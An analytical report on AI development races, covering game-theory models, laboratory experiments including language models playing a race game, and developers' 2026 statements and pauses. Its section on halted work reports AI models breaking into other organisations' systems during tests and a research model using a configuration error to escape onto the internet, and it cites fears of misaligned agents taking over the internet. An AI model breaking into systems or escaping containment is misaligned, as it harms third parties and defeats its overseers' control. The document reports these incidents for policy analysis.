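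Only players who finished first, alone or tied, could suffer a setback, which meant losing everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of the player's choices that were unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. For example, if the maximum was 60 per cent, a winner who had played unsafely half the time faced a 30 per cent chance.

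From the second round on, people chose the unsafe option 64 per cent of the time when the maximum was 10 per cent, and 56 per cent of the time when it was either 60 or 90 per cent. People did not play more safely at 90 than at 60 per cent, although Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted before collecting data that they would. Each person's willingness to take risks, measured in a separate gamble, did not predict unsafe play.

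The researchers chose the analyses behind the other findings after seeing these results. The clearest finding is that people responded to their opponent. If a player had just chosen safely, the odds that their next choice would be unsafe were about 1.8 times as high when the opponent had just been unsafe, enough to raise a 50 per cent chance to 65 per cent. In the statistical model planned in advance, which accounts for differences between pairs in their general level of unsafe play, the odds were about 1.3 times as high, and the difference may be due to chance (p = 0.057).

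The effect in the paper's title is weaker still. After a round in which both players had been safe, each step that a player was behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third. This result is barely significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.048), and it is not significant if the analysis leaves out players' first-round choices (p = 0.113). After a round in which both had been unsafe, the same estimates show the reverse, that players who were ahead were slightly more likely to be unsafe again. The experiment gives some support to the idea that fear of falling behind drives unsafe development, but not enough to rely on.

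To explain the results, Fernández Domingos and Han added a fourth strategy to Han and colleagues' three, which starts unsafely and then copies the opponent. With a maximum risk of 10 or 60 per cent, the equilibria are this new strategy and always being unsafe. At 90 per cent, the only equilibrium is conditional safety. A conditionally safe player who meets an always-unsafe one stays half a step behind, loses the prize and avoids any setback. It earns 16.6 units on average, compared with 11.8 for the winner. If it were always unsafe too, it would average 6.8.

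This model matches the human data only if imitation is very noisy. When players reliably copy success, it predicts unsafe play 99 per cent of the time at the lowest risk, 98 per cent at the middle one and 2 per cent at the highest. In the best-fitting version, a player has only a 52 per cent chance of copying someone who earns 10 units more. If the four strategies were equally common, half of all choices would be unsafe whatever the danger, so a model with enough noise was bound to come fairly close to 56 per cent. People behaved as if danger mattered somewhat, but much less than the payoffs implied.

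### Language models in the same game

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven language models play the same game, each against a copy of itself. Over the first five rounds, people played unsafely 56 per cent of the time. The rate was 17 per cent for GPT-5-nano, 22 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5, 33 per cent for Claude Opus 5, 54 per cent for GPT-5.4-nano, and from 73 to 83 per cent for the three Gemini models.

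The models also differed in how they responded to danger. The table compares five of them with people and with the prediction for reliable imitators:

| Share of unsafe choices | Maximum risk 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction for reliable imitators | 99% | 98% | 2% |
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
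| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

Claude Opus 5 came closest to the predicted extremes. It acted unsafely in almost every decision at the lowest risk and in almost none at the highest.

A model can come close to the human average without playing like a person. Pham and colleagues compared how individual players acted over the first five rounds and found eleven common patterns, which covered 87 per cent of the cases. People showed all eleven, while 95 per cent of GPT-5-nano's cases fell into three. About half of GPT-5.4-nano's cases fitted none of them. The opponent's last move was by far the best predictor of what people did next. It was also the best predictor for Claude Sonnet 5, but it was almost no help in predicting what GPT-5-nano did.

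Instructions had a large effect too. Pham and colleagues told some models where their company's executive fell on a six-point scale from cautious to risk-seeking. Moving the executive from the cautious end to the risk-seeking end raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. A company that asked such a model for advice on a race could therefore get almost any answer by changing how it described itself.

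Only GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano played in races of three, four and five competitors. GPT-5-nano was unsafe 16, 27 and 22 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano 84, 87 and 84 per cent, so neither became steadily less safe as competitors were added. The effect of group size is hard to isolate because the payoffs changed with it.

It is also unclear how well the seven models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested understanding only in Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that is not among the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22 per cent of the time. Until someone runs the same test on the seven models, their choices are better evidence of how they react to this prompt than of how they would reason about a real race.

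### The chance of another round

Cooperation in the pacing model depends on the threat of renewed racing, which deters developers only if they value the future enough. Economists have tested this idea for decades with repeated prisoner's dilemmas in which each round has a set probability of being followed by another between the same pair. In Pedro Dal Bó's *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* (2005), people cooperated in roughly 10 per cent of choices when there was only one round, and in nearly 40 per cent when each round had a 75 per cent chance of being followed by another.

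A high chance of future rounds is not enough by itself to make people cooperate. In *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (2011), Dal Bó and Guillaume Fréchette varied both the chance of another round and R, the reward for cooperating together. The other payoffs were T = 50, P = 25 and S = 12. In the table, trust is how likely a player must think it is that the other will cooperate until betrayed, rather than never cooperate, for cooperation to be worthwhile. The cooperation rates are approximate.

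| Chance of another round | R | Trust needed | Cooperative choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 32 | no amount is enough | 10% |
| 50% | 40 | 72% | 20% |
| 50% | 48 | 38% | 35% |
| 75% | 32 | 81% | 20% |
| 75% | 40 | 27% | 60% |
| 75% | 48 | 16% | 75% |

In the second and fourth rows, lasting cooperation is an equilibrium, yet most people did not cooperate. Cooperation was common only where a player needed little trust to risk it. This supports asking how much trust cooperation needs. It also suggests that developers may not keep to a safe pace even when a model has an equilibrium in which they do.

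### Beliefs in a trust dilemma

Russell Cooper and three colleagues tested a trust dilemma in *Communication in Coordination Games* (1992). One option gave a player 800 points whatever the other player did. The second gave each player 1,000 points if both chose it, but nothing to a player who chose it alone. By the formula for critical odds, a player should choose the second option only if they think the other player is at least 80 per cent likely to choose it too. When players could not communicate, both took the certain 800 in 97 per cent of pairings in the later rounds.

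Cooper and colleagues then let players announce what they intended to do, without having to keep their word. The share of pairs that reached the better outcome was 53 per cent when one player could send a message and 91 per cent when both could. The payoffs had not changed, so the difference came from what players believed about each other.

AI developers might find each other's announcements harder to believe than the players in Cooper's game did. In that game, a player who took the certain 800 gained nothing by misleading the other. A developer that intends to race gains if its rival stops, so it has a reason to promise restraint even if it plans none. Experiments on games with this feature have had mixed results. Kenneth Clark, Stephen Kay and Martin Sefton (2001) found that messages helped much less, while Gary Charness (2000) found that they still worked well if players sent them before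 choosing their moves.

### Disasters that everyone shares

The closest laboratory evidence on a shared disaster comes from research on climate change. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* recounts an experiment in which Manfred Milinski and colleagues (2008) gave each member of a group of six €40. In each of ten rounds, each member could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reached €120, everyone kept the money they had left. If it didn't, there was a 10, 50 or 90 per cent chance that everyone lost it.

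If everyone pays a fair share, each player keeps €20. If nobody pays, each can expect €36 when the risk is 10 per cent, €20 when it is 50 per cent and €4 when it is 90 per cent. At 90 per cent, paying is clearly better for the group, but no one can reach the target alone, so the game is a trust dilemma for six players. Half of the groups reached the target at that risk, one in ten did at 50 per cent and none did at 10 per cent. Danger made people more careful, as Fudenberg and Koh's models predict and Tan's does not, but half of the groups still failed at 90 per cent. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma* notes that most groups in the experiment missed the target only narrowly.

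Unlike AI developers, these players knew exactly where the threshold was. According to *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, groups in such experiments usually coordinate well when they know the threshold, but coordination collapses when they are unsure of it.

A variation on Milinski's game shows why. Suppose that everyone has paid €20 and the risk is 90 per cent. If the target is known to be €120, a player who withholds €1 lowers their expected earnings by about €18. If the target is equally likely to be anywhere between €60 and €180, withholding €1 makes failure only slightly more likely. That costs the player about 15 cents on average, while keeping the euro brings an expected gain of 55 cents. Each player therefore pays less, although the group as a whole loses by it, so uncertainty makes the trust dilemma more like a prisoner's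 dilemma.

A small amount of uncertainty doesn't necessarily have this effect. If the range were only €10 wide and the group had paid enough to be safe anywhere in it, withholding €1 would cost about €1.70 on average. In *Sensitivity of collective action to uncertainty about climate tipping points* (2014), Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg found a dividing line between narrow ranges, where groups often avoided disaster, and wide ones, where they almost never did. Research that narrowed down where AI becomes dangerous could therefore help developers stop, even if it didn't make the technology safer.

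Groups in *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* also did better when players could tell each other how they felt and what they expected. Messages kept players who meant to contribute from giving up when the group fell behind, but had no effect on those who never meant to. Developers that never stop racing would presumably be just as hard to persuade.

None of these climate experiments includes a rival who gains by getting ahead, and the AI race experiments do not include a shared disaster. This difference can reverse the best choice. In Fernández Domingos and Han's game with a maximum risk of 90 per cent, a player facing an always-unsafe opponent earns 16.6 by staying half a step behind and 6.8 by racing just as hard. If the winner's setback wiped out both players, with one draw applying to both in a tie, staying behind would earn 1.7 and racing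 would still earn 6.8. Real races may lie between the two cases, since a laboratory in Gan's model bears part of the danger that its own speed adds.

The experiments are also limited by their small stakes. People in the race experiment could earn a bonus of at most £5, and those in Milinski's each had €40 to lose. Neither group risked anything beyond this money. Laboratory experiments can show whether people follow a rival's restraint, or whether they coordinate better when they know a threshold, but not how the head of a company would weigh a large fortune against a disaster that ends everything.

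## What do developers' words and actions in 2026 show?

The companies building the most advanced AI had tens of billions of dollars at stake in 2026, whereas people in the laboratory games could lose only a few pounds or euros. The companies' leaders also spoke and acted in public. But nobody controlled the conditions they acted under, so a pause or promise can have several explanations.

### How great developers think the danger is

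The best-known estimates date from before 2026. In 2025, Amodei put the chance that things would go very badly at 25 per cent, and Elon Musk, who heads xAI, put the chance of annihilation at 20 per cent. Hassabis gave no number but thought the risk was above zero and probably not negligible. Yann LeCun, while he was Meta's chief AI scientist, thought AI was less likely than an asteroid to wipe out humanity.

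These estimates don't all describe the same event, and they lack the time period that the models need. If Amodei's 25 per cent meant ruin and the risk were spread evenly over three years, the hazard rate would be about 0.096 per year. In the stopping model, a developer that counts only profit would then stop only if a year of its own progress added less than about 10 per cent to its profit. Pacing is easier to sustain. If safety work moves at half of full speed, two such developers gain by pacing together if a year of joint racing would add less than about 21 per cent to each one's profit. AI companies have been growing far faster than that, though progress in their models is only one of the reasons. At the danger Amodei stated, then, a company would probably hold back only if its leaders cared about more than profit or expected the danger to rise.

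Amodei does expect it to rise. In January he warned of a "real danger" of damage to civilisation, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). In September he feared, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned AI agents could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Worse could follow if AI grew more powerful without safeguards. AI companies would probably survive the first disaster, so it would not be ruin in the models' sense. Days before the essay, researchers at his company, Anthropic, had warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, according to Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace*.

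Anthropic's filing for its stock-market listing mentioned possible catastrophic outcomes, according to Under30CEO's *AI Development Speed Limits* (2026). Such legal documents are weaker evidence because companies list risks in them partly to protect themselves from lawsuits.

Developers now have some evidence of danger in common. Between July and September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems, according to a list in KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Such shared evidence should make the developers it alarms trust each other more.

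Amodei also rejects one of the models' assumptions. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he objects to treating AI as a roll of the dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because the risk depends on how carefully developers build it. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, the danger depends on how advanced the leading system is, regardless of who built it. If Amodei is right, a careful developer that stops may increase the danger by letting a careless one take the lead. Any developer that believes it is the careful one can use this argument to justify continuing. In Tan's model, developers that think this way may race faster as the danger grows.

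### What the money says about patience

Nobody outside a company can observe its discount rate. The financial figures for 2026 are large, but they tell us more about what a company would give up by stopping than about how long it is willing to wait:

- Anthropic's revenue was running at more than $65 billion a year by the end of July, according to a source cited in Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion*.
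- Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, up 77 per cent in a year, according to Tom's Hardware.
- Anthropic raised $81 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November, the largest such sale on record, as Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

Fast revenue growth may mean that progress is very profitable, which is a high α in the models, but it isn't evidence about r. Heavy investment in data centres, which take years to pay for themselves, could reflect either patience or fear of falling behind.

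Share prices don't show the two rates separately either. If profits grow steadily and safely, a company is worth its current profit divided by the difference between the discount rate and the growth rate. A company worth 20 times its profit could have patient investors who expect little growth (a discount rate of 10 per cent and growth of 5 per cent) or impatient ones who expect a lot (a discount rate of 30 per cent and growth of 25 per cent).

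Eleven days after Anthropic's listing, Amodei announced that the company would delay training its next model. This may show patience, because the announcement risked disappointing new shareholders. But the company may also have waited to announce the delay until it had sold the shares.

The best evidence of patience would be a company giving up profit for a later benefit. Amodei writes that Anthropic has often sacrificed revenue or much of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds the record mixed, saying that Anthropic made some good decisions that required sacrifice but did the opposite in other cases.

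### Who offered to slow down, and on what terms

In February, Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. This fits the frontrunner in Roussel and colleagues' model better than the leader in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model. The better fit suggests that Anthropic was thinking of a race that someone might win.

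In July, 1,171 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter about automating AI research. They wrote that each company and country was under intense pressure "not to unilaterally slow", and that the world lacked the tools to slow the whole frontier deliberately. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build those tools, but didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. The signatories included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed because the letter helped establish common knowledge that coordination might be necessary. Such common knowledge matters a great deal at medium trust, where a developer stops only if it expects willing rivals to stop at the same time.

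In his September essay, Amodei committed Anthropic to only one step regardless of what other developers did. That step, embedded evaluators, does not by itself slow progress. The second step, limits on the rate of progress, would need coordination among companies in democratic countries, and some forms of that coordination would need government support for legal reasons. A third step would involve China.

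Altman replied that he agreed "that we need to pace the frontier", according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. He also promised to match the commitment on evaluators. Hassabis and Musk expressed support too. Berkowitz reported that the four biggest laboratories' endorsements came within nine hours.

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, disagreed three days later. According to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, he implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down, and pointed out that Meta had already delayed its own Muse model over safety and security. If a developer slows down only for its own reasons, its rivals can't get it to slow down by offering to do the same. But if Meta is behind the frontier, its refusal adds no danger in Fudenberg and Koh's models until it catches up.

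In November, OpenAI's Pachocki made the proposal closest to the safety line in the pacing model. Developers would agree not to pass a certain level of capability until they could better understand and monitor AI behaviour. The limit would move when safety work reached an agreed milestone. He would measure capability partly by log-perplexity, which falls as models improve. On OpenAI's test data, it was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. OpenAI began solving open mathematical problems with a model at about 0.76 and expects further major capabilities at about 0.68 to 0.70, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026).

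Rosario (2026) notes in *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development* that Pachocki did not say what the first limit would be or give a starting date. The day after he published the proposal, no other laboratory had publicly responded, according to Infobae's *OpenAI propuso que las grandes empresas de IA acuerden límites comunes* (2026).

The measure also needs improvement. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, objects that Anthropic's models split text into more pieces, called tokens, than OpenAI's do, which lowers their perplexity per token. Suppose two equally capable models each have a prediction error of 1.2 per word. The model that uses 1.5 tokens per word has an error of 0.8 per token, and the one that uses 2 has an error of 0.6. A limit of 0.7 would stop only one of them. Measuring the error per character would remove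 this difference, but developers would still need common test data, and OpenAI's figures come from its private code.

**Governments.** In late September, Donald Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. The accord is voluntary, and none of these measures limits how fast companies develop AI. The United States and China also agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold further talks. The channel could help both countries learn about an accident, but neither has agreed to slow down. Amodei welcomes the channel but still wants to keep advanced chips from China, so he supports talks without offering China an equal position in the race.

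Amodei wrote in November that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons were that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that its benefits are great, and that he believes developers can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed that safe development was possible. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, likewise wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than lose human control. The stopping model implies that these promises are believable only from leaders who care about more than profit or who trust their rivals to follow.

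### What the companies actually halted

The companies did pause some of their work in 2026:

| Company and month | What it halted | For how long | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | reinforcement learning of models for release | two weeks | stronger controls after the Hugging Face attack |
| Anthropic, August | outside cybersecurity tests and riskier training environments | several weeks | its own models' break-ins during tests |
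| OpenAI, September | reinforcement learning and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days | a model's escape onto the internet |
| Anthropic, November | the main training of its next model | at least six weeks | higher safety standards |

In reinforcement learning, a model learns from rewards for what it does. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. OpenAI describes its August pause in *Path to Astra*, and Anthropic describes its own pause in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

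The August and September pauses were for repairs. In September, a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents look for other ways out of its closed research systems. They found previously unknown flaws, OpenAI fixed them, and training resumed on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The restart depended on the repairs, not on a rival's actions. Even a developer that intended to race forever would have to fix a system its models could escape from.

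The timing of OpenAI's disclosures would have made it hard for a rival to respond. OpenAI stopped on 20 September and made this public by the 25th. It restarted on 1 October but announced this only on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A rival that paused on hearing the news and waited for word that OpenAI had resumed would have paused for 28 days, including 22 after OpenAI had restarted. No outsider had confirmed all the repairs either. METR and the research organisation Redwood Research had reported new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems but had not checked the fixes.

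OpenAI also held back its new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in late September over safety concerns. This delayed the release, but a company can keep developing a model without releasing it.

Anthropic's November decision comes closer to pacing. The company raised the standards it must meet before training its next generation of models, and moved the start of training from November to January. Amodei said that no incident had prompted this. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, was moving more than 100 others, and had fixed more than 18,000 security problems. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026), Amodei said he would extend the delay if security was still unsatisfactory in January. The length of the delay therefore depends on safety work, as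 it does in the pacing model. But Anthropic judges for itself whether it has met the standard, and smaller-scale research will continue during the delay and recover some of the lost time.

Amodei says that leading American companies are often only a few months apart, while Chinese models are generally six to 12 months behind. A six-week delay would use up almost half of a three-month lead, and between an eighth and a quarter of the lead over China.

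Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build later ones, according to *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026). The wait would slow Anthropic by about a tenth if it produced a new model every four months and did no other work during the wait. The real effect is probably smaller because other work continues.

OpenAI did not respond with a delay of its own. Hours later, Altman and Brockman published their statement on human control, which proposed common standards. They wrote that OpenAI often makes important safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards, and that its September pause had come at a "real competitive cost".

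### Why companies might call for a slower pace

Some of these actions could be honest attempts to build trust. OpenAI published its perplexity figures even though, as Pachocki acknowledged, they give competitors a clearer picture of where it stands. Anthropic delayed a model although no incident forced it to. In Kydd's theory of trust, a concession is convincing if an untrustworthy rival would have been unlikely to make it.

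Invented numbers can illustrate how much a pause should count. Suppose a company starts with 50 per cent trust in its rival. If 95 per cent of stoppable developers and 90 per cent of never-stopping ones would pause to repair an escape, seeing such a pause raises trust only to 51 per cent. If 80 per cent of stoppable developers but only 50 per cent of never-stopping ones would voluntarily delay for six weeks, seeing such a delay raises trust to 62 per cent. Even the voluntary delay is ambiguous, since Anthropic used it partly to protect its models from theft, which any company would want to do.

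The record also resembles a trust dilemma in which developers keep racing. OpenAI complains that it can't tell whether others follow comparable standards, and the employees who signed the July letter described pressure not to slow down alone. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Mowshowitz read Amodei's January essay as committing to race because others would go ahead regardless.

But companies that keep racing may not want to stop. Amodei opposes a pause partly because of AI's benefits, and that objection would remain even if rivals held back. Mowshowitz asks him whether he would want an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined. If he would, he faces a trust dilemma about stopping. If not, more trust could at most persuade him to pace.

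Leading companies may also want regulation because it would hurt smaller competitors. Fudenberg and Koh cite Doctorow and Horowitz, who warn that government intervention could mainly protect established firms and their profits. Quartz read Amodei's January essay partly as an attempt to position his company.

Fixed costs are one way this could happen. If audits and evaluators cost every developer $200 million a year, a company with $65 billion in revenue would spend 0.3 per cent of it on them, and one with $1 billion would spend 20 per cent.

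An agreement to slow down could also raise profits even if AI posed no danger. Suppose two companies each have revenue of $60 billion and spend $40 billion on building better models, mostly to keep up with each other. If both halve that spending and keep their customers, each company's profit doubles from $20 billion to $40 billion. If only one cuts its spending, it may lose its customers. Both would then call for coordination and refuse to slow down alone, just as companies worried about disaster would. Development costs nothing in Fudenberg and Koh's models, so they leave out this motive.

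Amodei's detailed proposals fit this explanation less well. He wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and he does not want compliance with a federal law to shield companies from lawsuits. An incumbent looking for protection would normally want the opposite on both points. He also wants regulators to block the training or deployment of models that pass capability thresholds without enough improvement in safety. This limit would restrict the most advanced companies first and let others catch up. His support for keeping chips from China helps American companies, but it also follows from his fear of authoritarian states.

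In UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Bueno de Mesquita suggests that the motives can also coincide. A company can benefit from a rule and still be right that the race is dangerous.

The wish for protection explains the calls for regulation better than it explains a voluntary delay or the release of sensitive data. The evidence fits companies that would accept a somewhat slower pace but don't trust each other enough to slow down much on their own. Little of it suggests that any of them is ready to stop.

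### What evidence would separate the explanations

A company that is honestly offering to cooperate and a company stuck in a trust dilemma want the same thing. They differ in what they believe about their rivals, so they should act differently only when they can't check what a rival is doing. A company that mainly wants protection should act differently even when it can:

| Event | Willing and trusting | Willing but distrustful | Seeking protection |
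|---|---|---|---|
| A rival announces a pause that nobody can check | slows down | carries on | carries on |
| Outside evaluators confirm a rival's slowdown | slows down | slows down | carries on |
| Lawmakers propose a limit that lets smaller developers catch up | supports it | supports it | opposes it |

OpenAI's September pause was close to the event in the top row, and neither The Tribune nor The Straits Times mentioned a rival pausing in response. That is some evidence against high trust but little evidence about willingness, because the pause was short and for repairs.

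The outcome in the second row would be more informative, but it requires evaluators who can report a slowdown quickly and companies that announce a restart as promptly as a pause. Legislation may provide a test of the third kind. Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November elections, and some lawmakers want a Senate committee on AI, but Rosario reports that Trump opposes broad restrictions. The amendments that companies' lobbyists ask for in private would be stronger evidence than the companies' public statements about a bill.

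A company could also show that it is willing to stop by naming a limit it would soon reach. For OpenAI, that could be a log-perplexity of 0.70, since it already has a model at about 0.76. In January, Anthropic has to decide whether its security is good enough to begin training. Outsiders will learn more from that decision if Anthropic publishes the security standard in advance and lets its evaluators say whether the company has met it.
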